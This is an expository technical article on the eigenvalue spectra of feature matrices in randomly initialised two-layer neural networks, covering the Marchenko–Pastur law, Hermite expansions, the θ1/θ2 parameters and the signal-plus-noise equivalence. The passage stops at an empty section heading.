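# Nonlinear random matrix theory for the feature matrices of randomly initialised neural networks

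## What is the feature matrix of a random two-layer network, and what do its eigenvalues measure?

Random matrix theory is the branch of probability that studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Its classical results mostly concern matrices of independent random numbers, and sums and products of such matrices. *Recent Developments in Nonlinear Random Matrices* (Zhu, 2024) defines a nonlinear random matrix as the result of applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a random matrix. Interest in these matrices comes mainly from neural networks, because each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result.

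### The network and its matrices

A two-layer network takes an input vector x with n0 coordinates and passes it to n1 hidden neurons, whose weights form the rows of an n1 × n0 matrix W. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, divides it by √n0 and applies an activation function f, such as tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The readout then takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

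Before training, the entries of W are random. The basic model takes them to be independent with mean zero and variance one, and makes the same assumption about the input coordinates. The weighted sum inside a neuron then has n0 terms of variance one, so dividing it by √n0 gives it variance one. When n0 is large, the result is close to a standard Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Every neuron therefore applies f to a nearly Gaussian number, which is why Gaussian averages of f appear throughout the subject.

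Now let the columns of an n0 × m matrix X hold m samples. The outputs of all hidden neurons on all samples form the feature matrix

Y = f(WX/√n0),

with one row per neuron and one column per sample. The readout has access to nothing else. If W keeps its random values and only the readout learns, training reduces to linear regression on Y, a method known as random feature regression; Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, study it under its engineering name, the extreme learning machine. When all the weights learn, the same random Y is the starting point.

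Two square matrices summarise Y. The feature covariance M = YYᵀ/m is n1 × n1, and its entry (i, j) is the product of the outputs of neurons i and j, averaged over samples. The conjugate kernel K = YᵀY/n1 is m × m. Its entry for two samples is the product of their features, averaged over neurons, so it measures how similar the samples are after the hidden layer. Fan and Wang (2020) explain in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* that K governs training and generalisation when only the readout learns.

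The nonzero eigenvalues of K are those of M multiplied by m/n1, so either set determines the other. Suppose v is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ > 0, so that YYᵀv = mλv. Multiplying both sides by Yᵀ gives YᵀY(Yᵀv) = mλ(Yᵀv), and dividing by n1 shows that Yᵀv is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue (m/n1)λ. The same argument with Y and Yᵀ swapped gives the converse, so the nonzero eigenvalues match one to one.

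Apart from a scale factor of m/n1, the eigenvalues of M and K differ only in the number of zeros. With 1000 neurons and 2000 samples, M has 1000 eigenvalues. K has the same eigenvalues doubled, plus 1000 extra zeros because the rank of Y cannot exceed 1000. With more neurons than samples, M has n1 − m extra zeros. Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, include these in the limiting distribution as a point mass at zero of weight 1 − m/n1. Some papers divide YᵀY by m, which removes the scale factor.

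The function f is usually assumed to have mean zero under a standard Gaussian input, which can always be arranged by subtracting a constant. Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, point out that the limiting distribution does not depend on this assumption, because the constant changes Y only by a rank-one matrix, but that without it M has one very large eigenvalue. For example, ReLU has Gaussian mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Leaving it uncentred adds about 0.16 to every entry of M, which with 1000 neurons produces an eigenvalue of roughly 160, while the others stay of order one.

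### What an eigenvalue of M measures

Take a vector v of length one with one coordinate per neuron, and use it to combine the neurons' outputs into a single new feature. For sample μ, with feature vector y_μ (column μ of Y), the new feature has the value vᵀy_μ. Its mean square over the samples is

(1/m) Σ_μ (vᵀy_μ)² = vᵀMv.

For a centred f, this is approximately the variance of the combined feature. If v is an eigenvector, the right-hand side equals its eigenvalue, so each eigenvalue of M is the variance of the features along one direction in the space of neurons, as in principal component analysis of the hidden layer. The largest and smallest eigenvalues are the greatest and least variances that a unit-length combination can have.

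The average eigenvalue is not very informative, because multiplying f by a constant can set it to any positive value. It equals the mean squared entry of Y, which for large matrices is θ1, the Gaussian mean of f². Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output to variance one, also fixes the average but leaves the rest of the spectrum uncontrolled.

If all the eigenvalues were equal, M would be a multiple of the identity and the cloud of feature vectors would have the same width in every direction. When the eigenvalues are spread out, the cloud is long in some directions and nearly flat in others, and the readout needs large weights to use the flat ones. The usual measure of this spread is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), regard a highly skewed spectrum as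 a form of poor conditioning that is likely to impede learning. Their claim is about training, so the spectrum at initialisation cannot establish it alone.

### Three ways to make the matrix large

Exact formulas for the eigenvalues of a finite random matrix are rarely available, so the theory describes their limiting behaviour as the matrix grows. This limit depends on how the matrix's dimensions grow.

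In what statisticians call the classical regime, the network stays fixed while the number of samples m goes to infinity. Given W, M is an average of m independent matrices y_μy_μᵀ, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation, a fixed n1 × n1 matrix. If the features are independent noise of variance one, this expectation is the identity and every eigenvalue tends to 1.

If instead the samples stay fixed and the width n1 goes to infinity, K is an average over many independent neurons and converges to a fixed m × m matrix. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, discuss this case alongside the first, and the randomness disappears in both. Fan and Wang give the simple example f(x) = x, for which the infinite-width limit of K is the similarity matrix of the inputs, XᵀX/n0 in the scaling used here. When the width is only proportional to m, an additional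 noise component remains in the spectrum.

The proportional limit sends n0, n1 and m to infinity together with their ratios fixed:

φ = n0/m, ψ = n0/n1, γ = n1/m = φ/ψ.

Neither M nor K converges to its expectation in this limit, although each entry does. For pure noise, an off-diagonal entry of M has expectation zero and variance 1/m, so the squared entries of M − I, where I is the identity, add up to about n1²/m. Because M − I is symmetric, this sum equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The mean squared distance of M's n1 eigenvalues from 1 is therefore about n1/m = γ. With 1000 neurons and 2000 samples, the typical error is 0.02 in an entry and 0.7 in an eigenvalue.

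Pennington and Worah justify the regime by noting that successful architectures tend to have many samples and many parameters, often of roughly the same order. This is a fair comparison for the readout, which has n1 weights per output. It is looser for the whole network, because W alone has n0·n1 entries and outgrows m in the proportional limit. A better reason to use the regime is its accuracy at finite size, because the spread vanishes only as γ goes to zero, and does so slowly.

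### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The benchmark for everything that follows is the spectrum of pure noise. Let Z be an n1 × m matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance one. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ/m in the proportional limit. For γ ≤ 1 it has the density

ρ(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πγx) for λ₋ ≤ x ≤ λ₊, with edges λ± = (1 ± √γ)²,

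and it is zero elsewhere. For γ > 1 the same formula holds between the edges, and a point mass 1 − 1/γ sits at zero, in agreement with the count of zeros above.

For γ = 1/2, or two samples per neuron, √γ is about 0.707. The lower edge is 0.293² ≈ 0.086 and the upper edge is 1.707² ≈ 2.91, about 34 times as large. The density peaks near 0.17, so a large share of the eigenvalues is small, and a long tail of larger ones keeps the mean at 1. The true variance of the features is 1 in every direction, and El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, calls the difference between this single value and the limiting spread quite striking.

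| γ = n1/m | lower edge | upper edge | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 1442 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | infinite |

The eigenvalues are still visibly spread out even with a hundred samples per neuron, and the condition number diverges as the width approaches the number of samples. When γ exceeds 1, the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again. At γ = 2 they range from 0.17 to 5.83, and these endpoints are exactly twice those at γ = 1/2, which follows from the correspondence between M and K.

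The law describes the bulk, the continuous mass of eigenvalues. Each of the n1 eigenvalues has weight 1/n1, which vanishes in the limit, so the bulk can converge while a few outliers stay far from it. Independent noise with a finite fourth moment has no such outliers, and its largest eigenvalue converges to λ₊.

### The Stieltjes transform

For most random matrices there is no direct route to a density like ρ. The standard detour goes through the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution μ,

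g(z) = ∫ dμ(x)/(x − z),

for complex z with positive imaginary part. When μ is the set of eigenvalues of a finite matrix M, each with weight 1/n1, the integral becomes the average of 1/(λ − z), which is (1/n1) tr (M − zI)⁻¹. The matrix (M − zI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of M, and ordinary matrix algebra applies to it. That is the practical advantage: g is accessible without finding a single eigenvalue.

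The density comes back through the inversion formula

ρ(x) = lim (1/π) Im g(x + iε) as ε decreases to 0.

At z = x + iε, the term of the average for an eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ − x − iε). Its imaginary part, ε/((λ − x)² + ε²), is a bump in x centred at λ, with width about ε and area π. So (1/π) Im g(x + iε) is a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues, which sharpens as ε shrinks.

The Marchenko–Pastur law shows the method at work. Its transform solves a quadratic equation,

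γz g² − (1 − γ − z) g + 1 = 0,

with discriminant (1 − γ − z)² − 4γz = (z − λ₋)(z − λ₊). For real z = x outside the edges the discriminant is positive, g is real and the density is zero. Between the edges it is negative, and g has imaginary part √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋))/(2γx). Dividing by π gives ρ(x). The edges of the spectrum are thus the points where two solutions of an algebraic equation merge. For the feature matrix of a network the same scheme works with an equation of higher degree. Sign conventions differ between papers: Pennington and Worah put z − x in the denominator, so their transform is −g.

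### Why an entrywise function blocks the classical theory

Without the activation function, the problem is classical. Y = WX/√n0 is a product of two independent random matrices, and if X is fixed, each row of Y is a vector of independent numbers times a known matrix. Marchenko and Pastur's general theorem covers the fixed-X case by deriving the eigenvalues of the sample covariance from those of the true covariance. With a nonlinear f, the feature matrix f(WX/√n0) is no longer a product of two matrices with independent entries.

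The entries of Y are not independent, so the Marchenko–Pastur law cannot simply be applied to it. Entries in the same row share a neuron's weights, and entries in the same column share a sample. For f(x) = x, any two different entries are still exactly uncorrelated. The dependence first appears in groups of four entries. For two neurons i and j and two samples μ and ν, the product of the four entries at the corners of the rectangle has mean 1/n0. This is tiny, but about n1²m² such rectangles enter the mean squared eigenvalue, (1/n1) tr M², and together they add n1/n0 to it. Independent entries would give 1 + γ. With n0 = n1 = 1000 and m = 2000, the mean squared eigenvalue is therefore 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the variance of the eigenvalues is three times as large. Piccolo and Schröder prove that a nonlinear f leaves correlations of the same kind, around closed cycles of entries, with a strength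 that depends on f.

The usual proofs also fail because of this dependence. They rely on certain quadratic expressions in a row of the matrix staying close to their mean, and the standard derivation of this property assumes that the row's entries are independent or linear combinations of independent numbers. Louart and colleagues had to use a different argument for this step.

### Where the subject began

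Before 2017, the main results of this type concerned kernel matrices, whose entries are a function of the inner product of two samples. El Karoui studied matrices with entries f(XᵢᵀXⱼ/p) for n samples of dimension p, with p and n comparable. None of the usual methods of random matrix theory seemed workable to him for general f, so he approximated the matrix instead. In high dimension, the scaled inner product of two different samples is close to zero, and that of a sample with itself is close to a constant. A smooth f therefore acts almost like a linear function, and the kernel matrix behaves essentially like a sample covariance matrix.

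Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, scaled up the inner products so that they stay random as the dimension grows, and allowed the kernel function f to be discontinuous. They expanded f in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian input. This gave a new family of limiting eigenvalue distributions, whose Stieltjes transform solves an equation of degree at most three.

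In these kernel matrices f acts on products of data with data. In a network it acts on products of weights with data, and a further multiplication, YYᵀ, gives the matrix of interest. Two 2017 papers independently analysed this case. Louart and colleagues kept X fixed and let only W be random. Their limit holds for quite general data, but it depends on the m × m matrix of expected similarities between samples, which has to be computed for each dataset. Pennington and Worah made X random as well, with independent Gaussian entries. This removes any structure from the data, but it leads to an explicit equation of degree four for the Stieltjes transform of M, which depends on the activation function only through two numbers.

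## Why do only two numbers from the activation function shape the spectrum?

The limiting spectrum of M depends on the activation function f only through θ1 and θ2. Two random samples in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so a neuron's outputs on them are only weakly correlated. The linear component of f, whose size is θ2, accounts for nearly all of that correlation, and the rest of f acts as noise. The total variance θ1 enters because every output is perfectly correlated with itself.

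### The Hermite expansion

Let ξ be a standard Gaussian variable and let E denote the mean. The normalised Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … are the polynomials of increasing degree for which E[h_j(ξ)h_k(ξ)] is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The first four are

1, x, (x² − 1)/√2, (x³ − 3x)/√6.

Every f with a finite Gaussian mean square has an expansion in them,

f(x) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …, with a_k = E[f(ξ)h_k(ξ)].

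The coefficient a₀ is the Gaussian mean of f, so it vanishes for a centred f. The two parameters are

θ1 = E[f(ξ)²] = ∫ f(x)² e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx,

θ2 = (E[f′(ξ)])² = (∫ f′(x) e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx)².

Squaring the expansion and taking the mean removes the cross terms, so θ1 = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …. For θ2, integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the Gaussian density, whose derivative is −x times itself. This gives E[f′(ξ)] = E[ξf(ξ)] = a₁, so θ2 = a₁².

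Therefore θ2 ≤ θ1, with equality only when a₂, a₃ and all later coefficients are zero, so that f(x) = a₁x. The difference θ1 − θ2 is the variance left over after the best linear fit to f. The ratio θ2/θ1 is the share of the output's variance that this fit explains, which equals the squared correlation between a neuron's input and its output.

Multiplying f by a constant c multiplies θ1, θ2 and every eigenvalue of M by c². The shape of the spectrum therefore depends on f only through the ratio θ2/θ1, and θ1 sets the scale. The next coefficient, a₂, gives θ3 = a₂²/2, which does not affect the bulk but can help push an eigenvalue out of it.

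### One neuron and two samples

Take one neuron with weights w and two samples x_μ and x_ν. Its weighted sums are z_μ = w·x_μ/√n0 and z_ν = w·x_ν/√n0. Hold the samples fixed and average over Gaussian weights. Then z_μ and z_ν are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

ρ = x_μ·x_ν/n0.

This is a sum of n0 independent products, each with mean zero and variance one, divided by n0. So ρ has mean zero and variance 1/n0, and for n0 = 1000 its typical size is 0.03. The variance of z_μ is |x_μ|²/n0, which differs from 1 by an amount of the same order. We assume for now that this variance is exactly 1.

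Hermite polynomials are useful here because of a simple rule for correlated Gaussians: the mean of h_j(z_μ)h_k(z_ν) is ρᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. The proof uses the generating function

e^(sx − s²/2) = Σ_k sᵏ h_k(x)/√(k!).

We multiply this expression at x = z_μ by the same expression at x = z_ν, with t in place of s. The Gaussian mean of the product is e^(stρ) = Σ_k (st)ᵏρᵏ/k!. This series contains only equal powers of s and t, and comparing coefficients gives the rule.

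Applied to the expansion of f, the rule yields

E_w[f(z_μ)f(z_ν)] = a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + ….

*Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) calls this function of ρ the dual activation of f. Its value at ρ = 1 is θ1, and its slope at ρ = 0 is θ2. In the table of similarities between samples, the diagonal entries have ρ = 1 and all the others have ρ close to 0, so the function's behaviour elsewhere hardly affects the spectrum.

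For centred ReLU, a₁² = 0.25 and a₂² ≈ 0.080. In an off-diagonal entry with ρ = 0.03, the linear term is about 0.0075 and the quadratic term is about 0.00007, about a hundred times smaller. On the diagonal, where ρ = 1, all the squared coefficients count equally and add up to 0.341.

### From one neuron to four entries

For f(x) = x, the four entries of Y at the corners of a rectangle, formed by two neurons i and j and two samples μ and ν, have a mean product of 1/n0. The two-sample formula extends this to any f. Given the data, the two neurons are independent and have the same distribution, so

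E[Y_iμ Y_iν Y_jμ Y_jν | X] = (a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …)².

Averaging over the data as well gives a leading term of a₁⁴E[ρ²] = θ2²/n0. The corrections involve fourth powers of ρ and are of order 1/n0². For Gaussian data E[ρ⁴] is about 3/n0², so the largest corrections are 3a₂⁴/n0² and 6a₁²a₃²/n0². The variation in sample length, set aside above, shifts the bracket by an amount of order 1/n0 and also drops out at leading order. At n0 = 1000, the mean of the four-entry product is about 0.0000625 for centred ReLU and almost twice that for a linear function with the same θ1.

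Pennington and Worah reached the same value by integrating over Gaussian W and X together and approximating the integral for large n0. Their calculation covers closed loops of any length. When 2k different entries link k neurons and k samples in a ring, with k at least 2, the mean of their product is θ2ᵏ/n0^(k−1). The argument above explains the form of this result, since each neuron in the ring contributes a factor θ2ρ for its two neighbouring samples, and the product of the k correlations around the ring has mean n0^(1−k).

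### The second moment of M

These means determine the average squared eigenvalue of M, which is (1/n1) tr M². Written out in entries of Y, it is

(1/(n1m²)) Σ Y_iμ Y_jμ Y_jν Y_iν,

where the sum runs over all neurons i, j and all samples μ, ν. The terms fall into four groups.

| Indices | Number of terms | Mean of each term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = j, μ = ν | n1·m | E[f(ξ)⁴] | order 1/m |
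| i = j, μ ≠ ν | about n1·m² | θ1² | θ1² |
| i ≠ j, μ = ν | about n1²·m | θ1² | θ1²·n1/m |
| i ≠ j, μ ≠ ν | about n1²·m² | θ2²/n0 | θ2²·n1/n0 |

In the second and third rows each term is a product of two squared entries that are nearly independent, which gives θ1 twice. With n1/m = γ and n1/n0 = 1/ψ, the limit is

(1/n1) E tr M² → θ1²(1 + γ) + θ2²/ψ.

The average eigenvalue is θ1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is θ1²γ + θ2²/ψ. The first term is the eigenvalue variance that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for pure noise whose entries have variance θ1. The second term comes from the rectangles and equals the n1/n0 of the linear case multiplied by θ2².

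For 1000 inputs, 1000 neurons and 2000 samples, with f scaled so that θ1 = 1, the variance of the eigenvalues is 0.5 + θ2². This is 1.04 for centred ReLU, compared with 0.5 for pure noise and 1.5 for a linear function.

Higher moments follow the same pattern. The average of λᵏ over the eigenvalues λ of M is a sum over closed walks of 2k steps through the entries of Y. In the walks that survive the limit, an entry visited twice contributes θ1, and a longer loop contributes a power of θ2 as in the ring formula. The third moment, for example, tends to

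θ1³(1 + 3γ + γ²) + 3θ1θ2²(1 + γ)/ψ + θ2³/ψ².

Benigni and Péché give a general formula for the kth moment of the limiting distribution, which is a polynomial in θ1 and θ2 for every k. Because the distribution has bounded support, its moments determine it, so it depends on f only through θ1 and θ2. The proof that the contributions of all other walks vanish is in the later discussion of the moment method.

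If every neuron in a ring contributes its quadratic (a₂) term instead of its linear one, the mean product is of order n0^(−k), only one factor of n0 smaller than the leading value. Summed over all rings, these terms add an amount to tr Mᵏ that stays bounded as the matrix grows. A single eigenvalue can account for that amount, whereas the bulk contains about n1 eigenvalues. The quadratic component can therefore create an outlier without moving the bulk.

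### The signal-plus-noise model

The two-sample formula also leads to a linear matrix with the same spectrum. Keep its leading terms only: the mean of f(z_μ)f(z_ν) is θ2ρ for different samples and θ1 for a sample with itself. The covariance matrix of one row of Y, given the data, is then approximately

θ2·XᵀX/n0 + (θ1 − θ2)·I,

because the diagonal entries of XᵀX/n0 are close to 1. A Gaussian row with exactly this covariance is easy to construct. Take √θ2 times a random weighted sum of the inputs, and add independent noise of variance θ1 − θ2. Doing this for every neuron gives

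√θ2·WX/√n0 + √(θ1 − θ2)·Z,

where Z is an n1 × m matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. The first term is the signal, a linear network applied to the data. The second is noise that carries no information about the data.

Péché (2019), in *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*, showed that this model has the same limiting spectrum as the nonlinear feature matrix. Her result means that the degree-four equation for the spectrum, which is hard to interpret, describes a familiar kind of matrix. Statisticians had long studied such "information plus noise" matrices, with a fixed or random signal of the same size as the noise.

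We can check the model against the second moment. Each entry of the model has variance θ2 + (θ1 − θ2) = θ1. In the product of four different entries at the corners of a rectangle, every term that contains an entry of Z averages to zero, and the signal alone contributes θ2²/n0. The model therefore gives the same table of terms as above, except for the first row, which vanishes in the limit.

The result is surprising because the nonlinear remainder f(z) − a₁z is a deterministic function of the same weighted sum z as the linear part. Orthogonality of the Hermite polynomials makes the two uncorrelated at each entry, but they are far from independent. Yet for the bulk of the spectrum, the network behaves as if the remainder were random noise drawn afresh for every neuron and sample. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, call this the "linear plus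 chaos" phenomenon. For odd polynomials f, they show that each Hermite term beyond the linear one behaves like its own Gaussian matrix, independent of the signal and of the matrices for the other terms. They also show that the decomposition still holds when the variances of the weights and inputs differ from entry to entry, but its coefficients then vary across the matrix.

If θ2 = θ1, the noise disappears and M is the covariance matrix of a product of two Gaussian matrices. If θ2 = 0, the signal disappears and the bulk of the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with variance θ1, as it would if the features were pure noise.

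### What the model reproduces

The equivalence concerns the limiting bulk of the spectrum. For any fixed interval, the share of M's eigenvalues in that interval approaches the same value for the network and the model, and the same is true of K's eigenvalues.

The entries of the two matrices can differ. With the sign function, every entry of Y is 1 or −1, while the entries of the model take continuous values. Péché's model also uses matrices W and X that are independent of those in the network, so it cannot predict the output of a particular neuron on a particular sample.

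Matrices with the same limiting distribution can have different outliers, so Dabo and Male call matrices "spectral equivalent" if their limiting distributions agree and "strongly spectral equivalent" if their outliers also agree. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel of single-layered neural networks*, proved that the largest eigenvalue of M converges to the edge of the bulk when θ3 = 0. In general, they had to add a matrix of rank two to the model to get the largest eigenvalue right, and even then they do not expect the corresponding eigenvector to agree.

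All of this assumes inputs with independent entries. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for clustered data, a linear model can miss outliers that carry the class labels.

Within these limits, numerical experiments support the claim that two numbers suffice. Pennington and Worah drew random polynomials of degree five with a prescribed ratio θ2/θ1 by fixing a₁ and choosing the remaining coefficients at random, constrained only by a fixed sum of squares. They computed the training loss of ridge regression on random targets, which depends on f only through the spectrum. The simulated losses matched the theoretical curves for the prescribed ratios, although each simulation used a different polynomial.

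### The ratio for common activation functions

Calculating the ratio takes two Gaussian integrals. For ReLU, f′ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so E[f′(ξ)] = 1/2 and θ2 = 1/4. The mean square of ReLU is half that of ξ, which is 1/2, and its mean is 1/√(2π). Centring subtracts the squared mean:

θ1 = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so θ2/θ1 = 0.25/0.341 ≈ 0.733.

For the sine, the dual activation has a closed form. The identity sin z_μ sin z_ν = ½[cos(z_μ − z_ν) − cos(z_μ + z_ν)] and the Gaussian mean E[cos(σξ)] = e^(−σ²/2) give

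E[sin z_μ sin z_ν] = ½[e^(−(1−ρ)) − e^(−(1+ρ))] = sinh(ρ)/e.

Its slope at zero is θ2 = 1/e ≈ 0.368 and its value at one is θ1 = sinh(1)/e ≈ 0.432. The ratio θ2/θ1 is 1/sinh(1) ≈ 0.851.

The table lists these and other functions for unit-variance weights and inputs. The last column gives the variance of the eigenvalues when θ1 is scaled to 1, for γ = 1/2 and ψ = 1.

| Activation function | θ1 | θ2 | θ2/θ1 | eigenvalue variance |
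|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| tanh(x) | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.931 | 1.37 |
| erf(x) | 0.465 | 0.424 | 0.914 | 1.33 |
| sin(x) | 0.432 | 0.368 | 0.851 | 1.22 |
| ReLU, centred | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.733 | 1.04 |
| sign(x) | 1 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.91 |
| \|x\|, centred | 0.363 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| cos(x), centred | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the sign function, which has no derivative at zero, θ2 comes from the equivalent formula a₁ = E[ξf(ξ)] = E|ξ| = √(2/π).

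Published values of the ratio sometimes differ because of centring. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020), a study of test error in random feature models, gives 0.5 for ReLU. This is the value for the uncentred function, (1/4)/(1/2), where the denominator is larger because it includes the squared mean.

Proofs do not cover every row equally. Benigni and Péché's argument requires a real analytic f, which excludes ReLU, the sign function and |x|. The second-moment calculation needs no such smoothness, only a finite Gaussian mean of f⁴. Pennington and Worah also tested the full distribution on a family that includes two of these functions, max(x, 0) + α·max(−x, 0), centred and scaled. At α = −1 it is linear, at α = 0 it is ReLU and at α = 1 it is the absolute value. The ratio falls along the way:

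θ2/θ1 = (1 − α)² / (2(1 + α²) − (2/π)(1 + α)²).

It is 0.884 at α = −1/4, which is a leaky ReLU with slope 1/4 for negative inputs, and 0.498 at α = 1/4. For all five values of α, the distance between the simulated and predicted densities shrank towards zero as the width grew.

The zeros in the table follow from symmetry. If f is even, then xf(x) is odd and its integral against the symmetric Gaussian density is zero, so a₁ = 0 and θ2 = 0. The best linear fit to an even function is a flat line because the function has the same value at x and −x.

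A function with a₁ = 0 need not be even. For example, x³ − 3x is odd, but it has a₁ = 0 because it is a multiple of h₃. Pennington and Worah give another odd example, erf(x) times the difference between a constant and a Gaussian bump. They nevertheless suggest θ2 as a crude measure of oddness, and these examples show that it is very crude. The function x³ is also odd, but its ratio θ2/θ1 is 9/15 = 0.6, lower than that of ReLU.

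The ratio also depends on the scale of the weights and inputs. If the weighted sums have variance σ² instead of 1, f(x) is replaced by f(σx), and the ratio for the sine becomes σ²/sinh(σ²). This ratio is 0.99 for σ² = 1/4, where the inputs stay in the nearly straight part of the curve, and 0.15 for σ² = 4, where they spread over several bends. ReLU, the sign function and |x| keep the same ratio at every scale, because rescaling their input only multiplies their output by a constant or leaves it unchanged.

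## What does the limiting spectrum look like, and how is it computed?

For a general activation function, the Stieltjes transform g(z) of M's limiting eigenvalue density solves a polynomial equation of degree four. The density itself has no simple formula, but it can be computed by solving this equation at successive values of z. A variant of the same calculation gives the edges of the bulk.

### The theorem

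Piccolo and Schröder prove the result under the following assumptions. The entries of W are independent and share one distribution, and so do the entries of X. Both distributions have mean zero, variance one and finite moments of every order. The activation function f is smooth and has Gaussian mean zero. The sizes n0, n1 and m grow in the proportional limit. Then, with probability one, the eigenvalue distribution of M converges to a fixed distribution μ, whose Stieltjes transform g satisfies

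1 + zg = (θ1 − (θ2/ψ)(1 + zg))·g·(1 − γ(1 + zg)) + (θ2(θ1 − θ2)/ψ)·g²·(1 − γ(1 + zg))².

Here z is a complex number above the real axis and g is short for g(z). As before, γ = n1/m and ψ = n0/n1. Two expressions recur. The first, 1 + zg, is the average of λ/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of M. The second, 1 − γ(1 + zg), is −z times the Stieltjes transform of the m × m matrix YᵀY/m, which has one row and column per sample and the same nonzero eigenvalues as M.

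Pennington and Worah first derived an equivalent equation for Gaussian W and X. Benigni and Péché extended it to any independent entries whose tails decay faster than exponentially, so Gaussian and uniform initial weights give the same limit. Structure in the data does change the limit, and leads to a different equation that involves the spectrum of the data.

The equation is exact only in the limit. For a finite network, Piccolo and Schröder show that its two sides differ by at most n1^(−δ) for some δ > 0, as long as the imaginary part of z stays above roughly n1^(−1/4), which is about 0.14 for 3000 neurons. The imaginary part is also the width over which the spectrum is smoothed, so the proof controls the spectrum only at a coarse resolution. Simulations are needed to check how well the limit describes finer detail.

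A substitution makes the quartic easier to read. Let

s = g·(1 − γ(1 + zg)).

The quartic then becomes

1 + zg = (θ1 − θ2)s + θ2s/(1 + θ2s/ψ).

The first term on the right comes from the noise in the signal-plus-noise model, and the second from the signal. *Complex Product Random Matrices with Conjugate Mixing* (Kanazawa, 2026) derives this form directly from the signal-plus-noise matrix, without an activation function. The derivation assumes that certain averages converge to constants, whereas Péché proved the equivalence of the two spectra.

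We can also check the equation against the moments of M. For large z, g = −1/z − m₁/z² − m₂/z³ − …, where m₁ and m₂ are the first two moments. Substituting this series into the equation and comparing powers of 1/z gives m₁ = θ1 and m₂ = θ1²(1 + γ) + θ2²/ψ. Counting walks through the entries of Y gives the same values.

### The two special cases

If θ2 = 0, the signal term vanishes and the equation reduces to

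1 + zg = θ1·g·(1 − γ(1 + zg)).

For θ1 = 1 this is the quadratic equation of the Marchenko–Pastur law. When n0 = n1, the data covariance XXᵀ/m has the same limiting spectrum, so a layer whose activation function has θ1 = 1 changes the data but not the limiting eigenvalue distribution of their covariance.

Suppose each neuron adds its own random bias to its weighted sum, the same for all samples. Piccolo and Schröder prove that the quartic still holds with altered parameters, and that M gains one outlier that grows in proportion to n1. With this bias, θ2 is now strictly positive for every non-constant f. For |x|, this is because the bias shifts the function sideways, so it is no longer symmetric around the typical input.

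If θ1 = θ2, the function is linear. The last term of the quartic drops out, and what remains is a cubic:

1 + zg = θ1·g·(1 − γ(1 + zg))·(1 − (1 + zg)/ψ).

This is the equation for a product of two Gaussian matrices. It has one more factor than the Marchenko–Pastur equation, and that factor accounts for the second matrix.

When n0 = n1 = m and θ1 = 1, both special cases have explicit densities, which Penson and Życzkowski (2011) give in *Product of Ginibre matrices*. The Marchenko–Pastur density is

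√(1 − x/4)/(π√x) on the interval from 0 to 4.

For the product, let c = (27 + 3√(81 − 12x))^(1/3). The density is then

(2^(1/3)·√3/(12π)) · (2^(1/3)·c² − 6x^(1/3)) / (x^(2/3)·c) on the interval from 0 to 27/4.

The moments of the first are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, …, and those of the second are 1, 3, 12, 55, …. The general formulas for the second and third moments here become 2 + θ2² and 5 + 6θ2² + θ2³, which match the first sequence at θ2 = 0 and the second at θ2 = 1.

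The product has both larger and smaller eigenvalues than pure noise. About 35% of its eigenvalues lie below 0.1, compared with 20% under the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise. Its density diverges at zero like x^(−2/3), whereas the Marchenko–Pastur density diverges like x^(−1/2).

An activation function between the two extremes always has the milder divergence. To see this, set g = c/√z in the quartic and let z go to zero. For n0 = n1 = m and θ1 = 1, the terms that survive are

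1 = −(1 − θ2)c² + θ2(1 − θ2)c⁴.

For every θ2 between 0 and 1, this equation has a solution with negative c², which makes g imaginary and proportional to x^(−1/2). For centred ReLU, c² is about −1.68, and the density near zero is about 1.3 times the Marchenko–Pastur density. At θ2 = 1 the right-hand side is zero and the equation has no solution, so only an exactly linear function has the steeper divergence.

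### From the equation to the density

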